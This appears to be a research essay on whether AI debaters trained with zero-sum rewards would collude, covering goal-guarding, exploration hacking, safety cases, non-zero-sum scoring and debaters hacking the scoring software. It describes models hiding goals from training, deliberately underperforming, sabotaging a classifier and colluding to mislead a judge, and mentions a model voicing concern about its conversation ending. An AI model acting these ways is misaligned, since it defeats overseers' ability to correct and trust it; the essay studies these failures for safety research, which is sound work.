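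### A model that counts every copy's reward

A model can have a goal beyond the episode without wanting to make paperclips or take over the world. It could want reward, as reward-seeking Bob does, but value the reward of every copy that runs on its weights. It would then have no reason to compete in a zero-sum debate against itself, because the copies' total reward is the same whichever one wins.

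The two debaters' rewards add up to 1 whoever wins, so a model that values the sum is indifferent between exposing the flaw and colluding by staying silent. Any other preference, even a slight one, can then decide what it does.

The penalties for long critiques and badly formatted reasoning are one such thing, since the copies can raise their total reward by avoiding them. A Bob who cared only about the total would write a short, well-formatted critique and not mind whether it found anything.

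Rewards from other tasks could give Bob a stronger reason to stay silent. Suppose Alice's code passes its tests only because it exploits a bug in the testing system. If Bob exposes the trick, the developers may fix the bug, and copies working on later coding tasks, which involve no debate, would lose the reward they could have gained from it. If the fix reduces reward by 0.1 in each of a hundred later episodes, the copies lose 10 in total, while Alice and Bob's combined reward from the debate is 1 either way. Bob then does best by hiding the trick, although the debate is still zero-sum.

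Developers could give Bob an opponent that runs on different weights. If he identifies only with copies of himself, the opponent's reward no longer matters to him and he again has a reason to win. This won't help if he identifies with every model that has the same brand name.

There is some reason to expect a model to think of itself this broadly, at least early in reinforcement learning. Before that, it learns from text in which people refer to an AI by its model name, as if it were one individual. Companies may then train it to have a consistent character. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, for example, aims for a stable sense of identity and relies on behavioural limits that are the same for every copy. If this training comes before most of the reinforcement learning, the "self" whose reward the model learns to seek might be the weights, or all models called Claude.

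The experimental evidence for this is thin. One hint comes from a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. When asked to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such exploits, the model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly. Nobody was going to use the classifier in that episode, so the sabotage could have helped only in other episodes. But the researchers had built the model to show bad behaviour, although they took its tasks from real training. A hint in the other direction is that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single copy in that conversation.

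### Removing the goal or teaching it to hide

Even if Bob is indifferent to losing because he regards the loss as a gift to himself, his silence still scores 0.125 in training. Over many debates, the pressure from these scores could turn him into a model that wants only the current reward, or it could leave his goal in place and teach him not to act on it while training can still change him.

Supporters of debate have good reasons to expect training to remove goals beyond the episode. Carlsmith suggests that developers offer a model the chance to give up reward now for more of what it wants later, then train against that choice. Bob faces this choice whenever he debates Alice, a copy of himself, and she makes a mistake he'd like to hide. Models also face it in other kinds of training where episodes affect one another. In a technique called confessions, a model finishes a task and then, in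 a separate episode, earns reward for honestly explaining what it did. A model that protects its earlier self's reward will hide the tricks it used and score worse. When copies work on parts of one program and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that helps another loses time and reward. Where episodes don't interact, a wish to help other copies may not reduce reward, so it can survive training even if the model doesn't hide it.

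A desire for all copies to get reward may also be easier to train away than most long-term goals. It is very similar to wanting reward for this copy alone, so a small change in what the model regards as itself may be enough. The model is also constantly tempted to act on this desire. A model that wants paperclips knows it cannot make any during a debate and loses little by waiting, whereas a model that wants reward for its copies can help one immediately and thereby reveal its goal. If it cares about its copies only over the next few days, it has no reason to resist a change to its goals that takes effect after that.

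Goal-guarding also takes some skill. Bob has to work out which debates are part of training, and he reveals himself whenever he gets this wrong. He also spends effort on plans that don't improve his critique, and training may penalize that effort to a degree that depends on the set-up. Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of Bob's private reasoning, so the penalty for extra planning in their experiment was probably small.

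Their main hope is that debate will prevent bad goals from forming. They give the example of a coding agent that learns to edit the tests it is supposed to pass. If it often earns reward this way, it may start to act as though the ends justify the means on other tasks too. A debate opponent that catches the trick makes the reward more accurate, so the agent no longer learns that cheating works. This would stop some beyond-episode goals from arising, but not those a model has already learned from its training text or from other tasks.

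The strongest reply comes from how the algorithm compares critiques. Suppose four sampled critiques all expose Alice's flaw and earn 0.75. In two of them Bob wanted the reward, and in the other two he wanted to protect a goal. Each critique's reward equals the average, so its advantage is zero and the verdict doesn't lead training to favour either motive. If a fifth critique omits the flaw, training discourages it and reinforces the other four equally. Debate can therefore train Bob to attack, but its reward doesn't distinguish between the motives that lead him to do so.

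A model that seeks reward has also already learned to predict what its overseers will notice and approve, which is much of what any model needs to hide goals it wants to protect from training. Carlsmith's hope of training away goals that extend beyond the episode applies before the model has situational awareness. Afterwards, a model that wants gold coins over all time may refuse to give up coins in this episode for coins later, because it recognizes the offer as a test. Language models learn about AI training from text before they take part in a debate, so the period when this test works could be short.

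Developers may also select for models that hide their goals, because they are likely to reject or retrain a model that misbehaves in their evaluations, and a model that hides its goals is less likely to misbehave there. Goals can also drift after training. A debater that wanted only the current reward might pass notes to later copies and gradually come to care about their reward too. It would have little reason to resist a slight change in its goals that didn't reduce its current reward. If developers keep training the model while it is in use, interactions between episodes might push it back toward wanting only the current reward.

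One tentative estimate, based on judgement, covers near-future models that seek reward. It assigns 55% to models that want only the current episode's reward, 25% to models that want reward beyond the episode and guard that goal, and 20% to models that want reward beyond the episode but do not guard that goal. The figure for on-episode models is higher because of an expectation that near-future models will guard their goals poorly, have an easily changed idea of themselves, and train in episodes that sometimes interact.

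Debate training would most directly affect the 20% with unguarded goals, because those models would concede during training. If it turned all of them into on-episode reward-seekers and left the others alone, the split would be 75% to 25%. If it instead taught all of them to guard their goals, the split would be 55% to 45%. The transcripts would look equally clean in both cases. This calculation is rough, since the original estimate already allows for some interaction between episodes, but it shows how much depends on an open question: when a goal and a way of pursuing it fail together, does training change the goal or only the way of pursuing it?

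## The reply that training may never try the winning attack

Reinforcement learning strengthens only the replies that a model produces. The argument that every concession lowers Bob's reward therefore depended on some of his sampled critiques attacking Alice's flaw. If none do, training may never make him more likely to attack it, even if doing so would gain him a large reward under the zero-sum rule.

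How much this matters depends on how often Bob attacks to begin with, and on why he doesn't attack more.

### How long a rare attack takes to learn

Suppose that whenever Bob meets a certain kind of flaw, he attacks with probability p and otherwise stays silent. Attacking earns him D more than silence, and in the running example D = 0.625. Let one trainable number θ set p through the softmax function, which for two options is

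p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The textbook update moves θ in the direction that raises Bob's average reward. With a step size of 1, θ grows at the rate D·p(1 − p). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p grows at the rate

dp/dt = D·p²(1 − p)².

Rarity slows learning in two ways. Bob's attacks seldom appear among the samples, and when one does, the update multiplies its probability, which adds little because that probability is small. At p = 0.001, the probability grows about 60,000 times more slowly than at p = 0.5.

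Integrating from a starting probability p₀ gives the amount of training needed to reach p = 0.5:

T = (1/D) × [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)].

| Starting probability of attack | Units of training to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 21 |
| 0.01 | about 170 |
| 0.001 | about 1,600 |
| 0.0001 | about 16,000 |

For rare attacks the first term dominates, so an attack ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. An objection worth only one vote, with D = 0.125, takes five times as long as the table shows.

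These figures are illustrative, and a unit of training doesn't correspond to a step in any real system. The calculation assumes that Bob has only two possible replies, that the judge always gives the attack a reward of D, that each update follows the exact average instead of a noisy sample, and that nothing Bob learns about other flaws carries over to this one. It also counts only debates that contain the flaw, so if one debate in a thousand contains it, the times are a thousand times longer. Real updates are also more uneven, because with four sampled critiques per solution and p = 0.0001, only about one group in 2,500 includes an attack.

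In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyse the same kind of update with a separate trainable number for each option, which halves the times in the table. They prove that the update eventually finds the best option if it uses exact averages. After t steps, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best option has at any point in training, so the guarantee is weak when c is tiny.

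With more than two options, the best one can also become rarer before it becomes more common. Suppose Bob can expose the flaw for a reward of 0.75, raise a quibble for 0.625 or stay silent for 0.125, and currently does these 5%, 80% and 15% of the time. His average reward is about 0.56. Exposing the flaw earns more than that, so the update raises its number, but it raises the quibble's number nearly six times as much because Bob quibbles so often. So for a while he exposes the flaw less and less, although it is his best reply. This effect can be worse in problems with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) describes a chain of states where the best action at one state keeps getting rarer until training has made progress at others, which may be relevant to debates with many rounds.

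Supporters of the argument can reply that Bob is a language model that has learned from many code reviews and referee reports, that its instructions ask for a critique, and that practice at exposing one kind of flaw should help it expose others. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Bob conceded less often as training went on. For ordinary mistakes in mathematics or code, p probably starts high enough that exploration is not a major obstacle. This is less clear for attacks unlike anything the model usually writes.

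Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much a response's starting probability matters in small language models. They rewarded a model only when it produced one particular film quotation. A model that started out producing it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Because the difference in size could also explain this, the researchers changed the probability directly by training models towards or away from the quotation beforehand. Models trained towards it learned quickly, and models trained away from it failed. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) supports this in theory, showing that for the kind of model it analyses, efficient exploration requires a starting model that already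 gives near-optimal responses enough probability.

Partial credit can get around this. When Clay and colleagues rewarded a model for getting closer to the target, training could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produced. Rewards based on vote shares may give Bob similar partial credit. If a vague doubt about the right step wins him one vote, training can strengthen vague doubts first, and sharper objections may follow. But this depends on the judge giving extra votes for near misses. If only the decisive objection changes the judge's votes, Bob faces the same problem as the model that had to produce a whole quotation by chance.

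### Missing the attack by accident or on purpose

Bob may never try an attack because nothing in his earlier training made it likely. This accidental under-exploration requires no goal. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids certain well-rewarded behaviours so that training cannot reinforce them. Brown, Kirch and colleagues, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, give collusion in debate as an example. An AI might go along with its debate partner because it doesn't want training to teach it to expose certain flaws, such as weaknesses it planted in a company's code and hopes to exploit later. They add that unwanted behaviour can also survive training because of ordinary defects in the set-up, without any strategy by the model.

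The inference from Bob's silence to his goals assumes that he sees the flaw and knows he would earn more by pointing it out. If accidental under-exploration means he has never earned anything from such an attack, he may not know this, or may not choose his replies by their expected reward at all. His silence is then no evidence of what he wants, and training does little to end it.

Under self-play, Alice and Bob have the same blind spots, so both may miss the same kind of error in thousands of debates. This can look very much like collusion, but it isn't collusion in the sense used here, because the debaters share no aim and follow no plan. The claim that collusion needs a goal beyond the episode still holds, but it is less useful to an overseer, since false answers get through either way.

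A competent on-episode reward-seeker should have less of this problem. If it notices the flaw and expects the judge to credit pointing it out, it will do so even if it has never made such an objection before. It can still fail to think of an attack or underestimate its value.

Exploration hacking fits the claim about goals much better, because only a model that cares about what happens later has a reason to influence its training by giving up reward now.

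But exploration hacking breaks a different step of the argument. Supporters reasoned that training would have corrected Bob if he had stayed silent, so a Bob who colludes must have attacked in training and held back later. An exploration hacker holds back during training too, because he expects training to reinforce the attack and change him, whereas a goal-guarding Bob attacks because he expects training to penalize his silence and change him.

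Whether Bob succeeds depends on how rarely he attacks. In the illustration, if he starts out attacking once in a hundred debates, he is attacking half the time after about 170 units of training. If he starts at once in ten thousand, reaching that point takes about 16,000 units. A model that already attacks most flaws of a given kind would have to stop almost completely before training pushed it back to attacking, whereas a model that rarely attacked them has few attacks to suppress.

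### A safety case built on unclaimed reward

In their safety case sketch for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl and colleagues treat untried behaviour as one of the main problems debate training has to solve. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Much of the evidence for their case doesn't exist yet, and the sketch sets out what a developer would have to show.

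The AI research agent in their scenario receives questions from developers and works on them for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. To argue that the agent cannot sabotage the research, they would defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could raise its average reward by much with a different policy.
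2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a chosen limit.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim assumes that serious sabotage takes many bad actions. Suppose it takes 50, and the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run. At an error rate of one in a thousand, an average run contains 10 bad actions, which is too few. If the debaters have not been pointing out errors and the true rate is one in a hundred, an average run contains 100.

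The first claim depends on exploration guarantees. A developer can show fairly easily that training has settled, since reward stops improving and the outputs look reasonable. But reward also stops improving if Bob never tries the attack that would raise it, so the developer also has to show that the debaters have settled near the best play available to them.

Buhl and colleagues suspect that exploration hacking is the most likely reason for training to get stuck, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. They separately list the ordinary case, where the algorithm gets stuck at a poor solution without anyone intending it. They have no good evidence against that either, though they hope learning theory might provide some.

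They ask about forgone reward instead of scheming because it is easier to define. Forgone reward is the gap between what a debater earns and what it could earn by acting differently. The test also doesn't require knowing Bob's motive. If he forgoes 0.625 by staying silent, the test counts that amount whether he overlooked the attack, wanted to protect a goal or hoped that Alice would win. It therefore covers both accidental and deliberate under-exploration, which an overseer reading transcripts might not be able to tell apart.

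The test is only as reliable as the reward. If the judge credits false objections, a Bob who wins every available vote isn't helping anyone, and more exploration could make him worse. The test would also fail to detect a missing attack that would earn Bob nothing, because he gives up no reward by not trying it.

A clean result during training doesn't rule out patient Bob, who leaves no reward unclaimed until he starts holding back. The third claim is meant to address this case. The developers would keep putting the agent's work through debate after deployment and retraining it on the results, so that Bob can never expect to go uncorrected. They would also put each finished paper through several debates and use it only if it passed all of them. Those extra debates would add little protection if the debaters shared a blind spot or a plan, so the checking model needs its own exploration guarantee.

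### What would count as a guarantee

Buhl and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that might support an exploration guarantee. Developers could train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They could sample many answers from a model they trust and use the best ones to estimate what the debater should be able to find with more training. They could examine the network's internals for signs that training stalled for lack of exploration. They could also build models that deliberately hack their exploration to find out which countermeasures work.

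Another proposal is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward doesn't fall significantly, this would count as evidence that she had not been exploration hacking. The same experiment gives the overseer information about Bob. Suppose Alice was earning 0.875 and Bob's extra training brings her down to 0.25. Then a much better attack was available to him, and he hadn't been using it. He may have been hiding it or may only just have learned it, but in either case the earlier training was incomplete.

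If Alice's reward stays at 0.875, there may be no winning attack, or the extra training may also have failed to find it. In the illustration, 1,000 more units of training would be more than enough for a Bob who starts at p = 0.01, but a Bob who starts at p = 0.0001 would reach only about 0.000107. Alice's reward would then barely change, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that there was no winning attack. The extra training has to explore better than the original training did, or it will miss the same attacks.

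One remedy is to show Bob the attacks he isn't trying. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes debaters that almost never make useful critiques as an important case of exploration hacking, and proposes training them aggressively on known or inserted flaws. If demonstrations raised p from 0.0001 to 0.1, the illustration would need only about 21 more units instead of 16,000. Overseers would also know exactly when Bob should have objected. It is uncertain how well he would then expose flaws nobody had planted.

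A developer must also decide how much unclaimed reward is too much. In the example from the prover-estimator theorem, Bob had to be within about 0.00004 of his best average payoff. A rough calculation suggests that measuring average reward that precisely would take more than ten million debates, given the noise from using eight votes per debate. Concentrating on the questions where concessions would do the most harm should make the problem easier, if the developer knows which questions those are.

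Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees "a major gap" and do not think their sketch can yet support a strong alignment argument. But they are optimistic that testing for missed reward will be easier than testing for scheming.

### A prize outside the debate

In the forum discussion of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, one reader describes debate as a game inside a larger game. In the inner game, the debaters compete as Go players do, and each gains by exposing the other. But if they understand their situation, they may see that researchers are using the game to control them, and that escaping this control is worth more than any verdict. Their best move may be to cooperate and deceive the judge. The reader compares them to prisoners whom a dictator forces to argue in front of another prisoner. Some of those prisoners would find a way to cooperate and escape, and more intelligent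 AIs might do so more reliably.

The reader accepts that the verdict rewards always add up to a constant, but adds a prize that both debaters could win at once. A deal between them can then leave both better off, which no deal over verdicts alone could do. The reader and supporters of the original argument agree that the motive to collude comes from a goal beyond the episode, in this case freedom from human control. They disagree about whether reward from the debate would be enough to prevent collusion.

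Buhl, who posts as Marie_DB, replied that she also worries about debaters colluding and that the exploration guarantees are meant to address this. A debater that deliberately keeps quiet about a flaw could have earned more reward by pointing it out. Evidence that a debater couldn't earn significantly more is therefore some evidence that it isn't colluding. She added that nobody knows yet whether any of the proposed methods will work.

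Her answer holds however valuable the outside prize is. Wanting to escape doesn't win Bob any votes, so if he stays silent in order to escape, he still gives up reward, and an overseer might detect the loss. But detecting collusion doesn't remove Bob's reason to collude, and the method works only if he gives up reward while someone is measuring it.

Another commenter doubts that anyone could get a guarantee for the hardest cases. Suppose an AI knows a password that its overseers could check but would never guess. A guarantee that covered this case would have to show that the AI reveals everything it knows that they can verify. The commenter thinks getting an AI to do this would be almost as hard as aligning it. Ordinary exploration could also fail, because the tree of possible arguments is exponentially large. And if debaters keep getting better with more training, an overseer will always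 find that they could earn more reward, and won't know how large a gap is acceptable.

The same commenter thinks developers could handle some cases of exploration hacking at limited capability levels. If so, exploration tests could still help compare training methods or catch large concessions, even if none could prove that a debater was holding nothing back.

### Early measurements

*Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained to underperform selectively. The models resisted reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, while maintaining their performance on related tasks. The paper also reports that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. These results make exploration hacking a realistic possibility, but the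 models that resisted training did so because researchers had taught them to, and a model that reasons about holding back may not be able to do it.

In one experiment on this problem in debate, Brown and colleagues first trained a small critic to accept false answers to health questions that it could answer correctly itself. It caught only about 8% of the false answers. They then trained it under a judge that penalized every false answer it missed. By the end of training it caught about 74% and was still improving. A critic without the habit had levelled off at around 90% much earlier. Weaker judges slowed the recovery further. Ordinary training might have done worse, because the researchers chose an algorithm that can discourage silence even when every sampled reply is silent.

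Their other experiment used self-play and zero-sum rewards. The debaters had instructions to answer wrongly on one topic, and training improved their answers on that topic slowly, and even more slowly when debates had more rounds. The main problem was that improvement on other topics had mostly stopped carrying over to this one. The researchers had first suspected collusion, since each extra round gives the debaters another chance to settle on the wrong answer. But the debaters agreed less on that topic than on the others, and trying to answer wrongly tended to lower their reward.

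The researchers had trained or instructed these small models to fail multiple-choice questions, so the experiments don't show how often such behaviour would arise by itself. They do show that a debater can keep giving bad answers through long training without colluding or having a long-term goal. In both experiments, an overseer who took that persistence as a sign of scheming would have been wrong.

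## Ways debaters could hold back without long-term goals

Trained debaters could collude without having goals beyond the episode if something within a single debate can make silence attractive, although supporters of the argument conclude that they can't. The scoring rules could do this, because many versions of debate are not strictly zero-sum. The debaters might want something that usually accompanies winning, other than winning itself. The judge might ignore an objection, so Bob loses nothing by leaving it out. Or Bob might just have learned to be agreeable.

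### When a confused judge costs both debaters

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that debaters have a reason to cooperate when their rewards don't add up to a constant. For example, a rule that rewards both debaters when both answers look good would encourage a deal like "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". A rule that penalizes both when the debate ends inconclusively could do the same.

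In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski quotes a 2020 example of such a penalty from Vojtěch Kovařík. A debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If confusing the judge leads to a draw, the debater should point out the flaw. If it makes both debaters lose, Kovařík says, pointing out the flaw becomes counterproductive.

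The example works if the extra 5% applies only when the judge is not confused. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and Bob has an even chance of winning if he stays silent, so he averages 0.5 from silence. If he attacks and confusion counts as a draw, he averages 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. If confusion counts as a loss for both, he averages 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, slightly less than from silence. A 30% risk of confusion, instead of 10%, would cut that average to 0.385.

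The penalty matters most to a debater who is doing well. With Kovařík's numbers, Bob still gains by attacking if his chance of winning is below 45%, because he has less to lose if the judge gets confused.

Bob's silence is neither collusion nor a concession, because the attack would have lowered his own reward. He would stay silent even if he cared nothing for Alice. But the false answer is still accepted, and training reinforces his silence because critiques that omit the attack score higher on average. A debater that wants only the current reward will therefore learn to stay silent.

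### A length penalty and the prisoner's dilemma

Developers sometimes penalize long critiques, and this can also break the zero-sum rule. Suppose each debater can write briefly or at length, and the judge favours length. If only one debater writes at length, it gets 0.7 of the votes. Otherwise they split the votes equally. Each debater that writes at length loses 0.1, which its opponent doesn't receive.

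| | Bob writes briefly | Bob writes at length |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice writes briefly** | Alice 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Alice 0.3, Bob 0.6 |
| **Alice writes at length** | Alice 0.6, Bob 0.3 | Alice 0.4, Bob 0.4 |

Each debater gains 0.1 by writing at length, whatever the other does. But if both write at length, each gets 0.4 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both were brief. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a pact to be brief would leave both better off, which no pact could do in a strictly zero-sum debate. The pact is harmless if the omitted words are padding, but it misleads the judge and counts as collusion if they would have explained a flaw.

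Demski says that the concern about collusion "over-anthropomorphizes the training process". He argues that if the algorithm trains on each episode alone, incentives to defect turn into actual defection. In the length example, the algorithm holds Alice's text fixed and compares several critiques from Bob. His long critiques earn 0.6 and his brief ones 0.5 if Alice was brief, or 0.4 and 0.3 if she wrote at length. Long critiques do better in both cases, and the algorithm never compares a debate in which both are brief with one in which both write at length. Training therefore pushes both debaters to write at length and earn 0.4 each, even though they would earn 0.5 each if both were brief.

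This is a good reply to the length example but not to Kovařík's confused judge. In that example, staying silent increases Bob's reward within the debate without any cooperation from Alice, so training on each episode alone teaches him to do it.

The reply also depends on the algorithm. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), small language models played games where they could cooperate or exploit each other. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated, while those trained in the ordinary way, each on its own reward, tended to exploit. That fits Demski's view, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives a reason for caution. Its test has an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so defecting always raises its reward now and lowers it at the next step. A learner that optimizes only the present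 reward should defect, yet some supposedly short-sighted algorithms learned to cooperate with their future selves.

Debaters could also sustain a pact within one episode if it contained many scored rounds. Suppose they play the length game repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that another follows. If one breaks the pact, both write at length from then on. The one who breaks it gains 0.1 at once and loses 0.1 in every later round, of which it can expect δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the pact is therefore at least as good as breaking it when

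δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

that is, when another round is at least as likely as not. Two debaters that care only about this episode's total reward could then keep a pact that hides flaws from the judge. This would be real collusion without any goal beyond the episode. Training could still prevent it by crediting each reply only with the reward from its own round, at the price of ignoring how a reply affects the rest of the debate.

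### Paying a debater to concede

Demski proposed a version of debate that is not zero-sum. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes scores 0 for that turn. Scores accumulate, and the debate may end after any turn.

The 2-point penalty for a defeat is meant to make honest debaters give up when they are wrong. If the penalty were only 1 point, a debater who had just lost a point could win it back with a false objection, and the debate might end before the opponent refuted it. With a 2-point penalty, a false objection that is sure to be refuted loses the debater more points than it gains.

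The same rule can discourage an honest objection. Suppose Alice gives a false answer. Bob has an 80% chance of convincing the judge that it is false, and Alice then has a 50% chance of defeating his objection with a misleading reply. Ignoring later turns, Bob's expected score from objecting is 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.2 points, so he is better off conceding. If he lost 1 point for a defeat instead of 2, his expected score would be 0.3 and he would object. As Demski puts it, a true refutation has to be twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it.

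If Bob concedes for this reason, he isn't colluding either. But Demski acknowledges that if debaters can always find a convincing reply, his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since each can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2. Both end up at −1 if each makes one successful attack, compared with 0 if neither attacks. A problem would also be hard to spot from transcripts, because debaters in his game concede as soon as they can when everyone is honest.

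A commenter pointed out that a dishonest first debater could benefit from this, because the second would concede rather than risk a reply. Demski later added a note admitting that he gives little argument for preferring scores that are not zero-sum.

### Debaters that are meant to cooperate

Some researchers remove the rivalry on purpose. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found that competing debaters invent evidence and overstate their case. They also proved that a competitive debate always has an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from the messages. That equilibrium is a worst case, and they accept that other researchers have found competitive debates that inform the judge. They suggest instead asking the debaters to supply missing evidence, look for weaknesses in their own claims and accept the other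 side's correct points.

The test task was to find mistakes in GPT-4's answers, with a score out of 100 that mainly penalizes missed mistakes. Over ten runs with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 as the debaters, cooperative debate averaged 83.5 and competitive debate 62.1. GPT-4o mini working alone averaged 81.0, slightly below cooperative debate and far above competitive debate.

But Chen and colleagues instructed the models instead of training them, so the result doesn't show what debaters would learn from a shared reward. In their formal version of the cooperative game, each debater's payoff is the amount of information its message carries about the correct answer. A developer would need the correct answers to calculate that payoff, but debate training has to work without them. The obvious substitute is the judge's approval, which brings back the risk that the debaters tell matching lies.

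*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two models toward the common goal of answering users safely without refusing reasonable requests. One model writes the answers and the other gives it feedback. This makes sense when the developer can reliably score those qualities. But if the scoring misses a flaw, the feedback model gains no reward for pointing it out and may lose some.

Cooperative training removes the incentive to find flaws that the other model would benefit from hiding. If the two models learned not to report such flaws in order to protect their shared reward, they would be colluding in the full sense. They would need no goal beyond the episode, because its reward would be their shared aim. This is consistent with the claim that a zero-sum reward punishes concessions, but it means the claim doesn't extend to every kind of debate.

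### Outcomes that both debaters count as winning

Debaters trained on zero-sum rewards may still have goals that are not zero-sum. Training favours whatever goals lead a model to win, and these could include goals that coincide with winning only in ordinary debates.

In the forum discussion of Kovařík's argument, one participant imagines a judge who rewards the winning AI by applying one volt to a wire in its circuitry. Each AI learns to want a high voltage in its own wire. Only one of them can get it in a normal debate, but both would be better off if they persuaded the judge to open their hardware and connect both wires to a high-voltage supply.

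The participant also imagines two AIs that learn different goals from the same button. One wants a human finger near the button, because that happens when it wins. The other wants no current to flow through the button, because that happens when the first AI loses. Both could get what they want if the judge disconnected the button and then pressed a finger against it.

Neither goal has to extend beyond the episode. An AI could want the voltage now and not care what happens later. If two such debaters let each other's false claims stand to persuade the judge, they would be colluding without a long-term goal.

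Kovařík replied that this problem isn't specific to debate. He argued that an AI that wants to tamper with buttons is dangerous on its own, and that developers should deal with that before they have two such AIs debate. His argument about zero-sum rewards assumes that they have dealt with it and that each debater wants only to be chosen by the judge. It is reasonable to treat the two problems separately, but his argument then doesn't cover a large part of the problem. If the debaters' goals are only close to winning, a zero-sum reward doesn't guarantee that their interests conflict in unusual situations.

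Debaters with exactly opposite goals can also both expect to gain if they disagree about the odds. In the participant's example, one debater believes that a physical constant is 123 and the other believes it is 124. They might jointly persuade the judge to let a third AI measure the constant and award the debate to whichever of them is right. If each is 90% sure that it is right, each expects a reward of 0.9, although the actual rewards will still add up to 1.

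Kovařík agreed this could happen, but said he had assumed the debaters were copies of each other, which would remove most of these cases. Copies would disagree only if something during the debate led them to different beliefs. Training should also help, since a debater that keeps accepting bad bets loses reward.

Using copies doesn't solve the problem with the wires, because each copy's goal is a high voltage in its own wire, and both goals can be met at once. The participant suggested that debate could still work with such substitute goals if both debaters had the same one. That is true of the button, which the judge either presses or doesn't, but not when each debater's goal concerns its own wire.

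In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised the related concern that a misaligned debater, Alice, might hack the software that runs the debate and break its zero-sum scoring, letting her and her opponent, Bob, both win every time. They argued that Bob could win by pointing out what she was doing.

Whether Alice's opponent would keep quiet depends on how much he could gain from the hack. If exposing her earns him 1 and the hack also earns him 1, he has no preference. If the hack can set his reward to 10, he does better by keeping quiet, even if he cares only about this debate. And if the algorithm trains on the altered reward, it will reinforce their behaviour. This would be collusion between on-episode reward-seekers, one of the clearest exceptions to the claim that collusion needs long-term goals. Supporters of that claim can fairly answer that the reward stopped being zero-sum when the hack succeeded.

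A developer could make the hack less attractive by calculating the rewards on a separate machine that rejects any pair that doesn't add up to 1. Alice could then gain from tampering only at Bob's expense, so he would have a reason to report it. As another precaution, *The “AI Debate” Debate* suggests putting the human moderator in a sealed room and ending the debate when the moderator leaves. The debaters would then gain nothing by tricking the moderator into running harmful code outside, because the verdict would already be final. This works only for debaters that care about the verdict, and it doesn't stop them from manipulating the moderator inside the room.

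Such hacks are probably rare to begin with. The forum participant thought it plausible that the strangest outcomes are easier to avoid than to reach, because random behaviour doesn't produce them. If so, it would help the overseer that debaters learn rare behaviour slowly, though this is a problem when the behaviour is a useful attack.

### Objections that would not move the judge

If Bob leaves out an objection, he loses only the votes it would have won. If it would have won none, he loses nothing, even in a perfectly zero-sum debate.

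Kovařík and Carey describe a question on which two ideal debaters tell the judge nothing useful. In one version of it, a lamp is on when an odd number of its four switches are up. The debaters can see the switches, but the judge can't. Each debater may report the positions of three switches, and the judge can catch any lie.

If Bob reports three switches and Alice reports none, the judge still thinks the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, because the remaining switch could change the answer. So neither debater gains by speaking if the other stays silent, even though together they could easily settle the question.

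The scoring makes the honest answer risky. Each debater loses points for how far its answer is from the judge's final belief, and gains points for how far its opponent's answer is from that belief. Suppose the lamp is on, Alice says so with certainty, and Bob says the chance is 50%. Bob then reports no switches and the judge stays at 50%, so Alice scores −0.5 and Bob scores 0.5. The best answer for both is therefore 50%, even though both know the lamp is on.

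Neither debater has made a concession, and they need no common plan, but to an overseer they would look like two experts conspiring to keep the judge ignorant. Kovařík and Carey suggest that one warning sign of a failing debate is a large change in the rewards when the debaters speak in the opposite order. This test would miss the problem in the lamp example, because the order makes no difference there.

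When the judge is a language model, an objection might win no votes because it is too technical or because the judge has already settled on a verdict. This is usually less worrying than the lamp example, since the objection wouldn't have changed the verdict. Omitting it still matters if it would have helped in combination with something Alice could have said, or if a more capable judge later reads the transcript.

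Real collusion is also possible when Bob loses no reward by staying silent. If critiques with and without the objection earn the same reward, training doesn't favour either, and any slight preference can decide which one Bob gives. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the general point that a debater can often choose among equally successful arguments to serve a hidden objective. That objective could be long-term, but it could also be as modest as wanting the debate to be pleasant.

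### Agreeable debaters and sympathy for a copy

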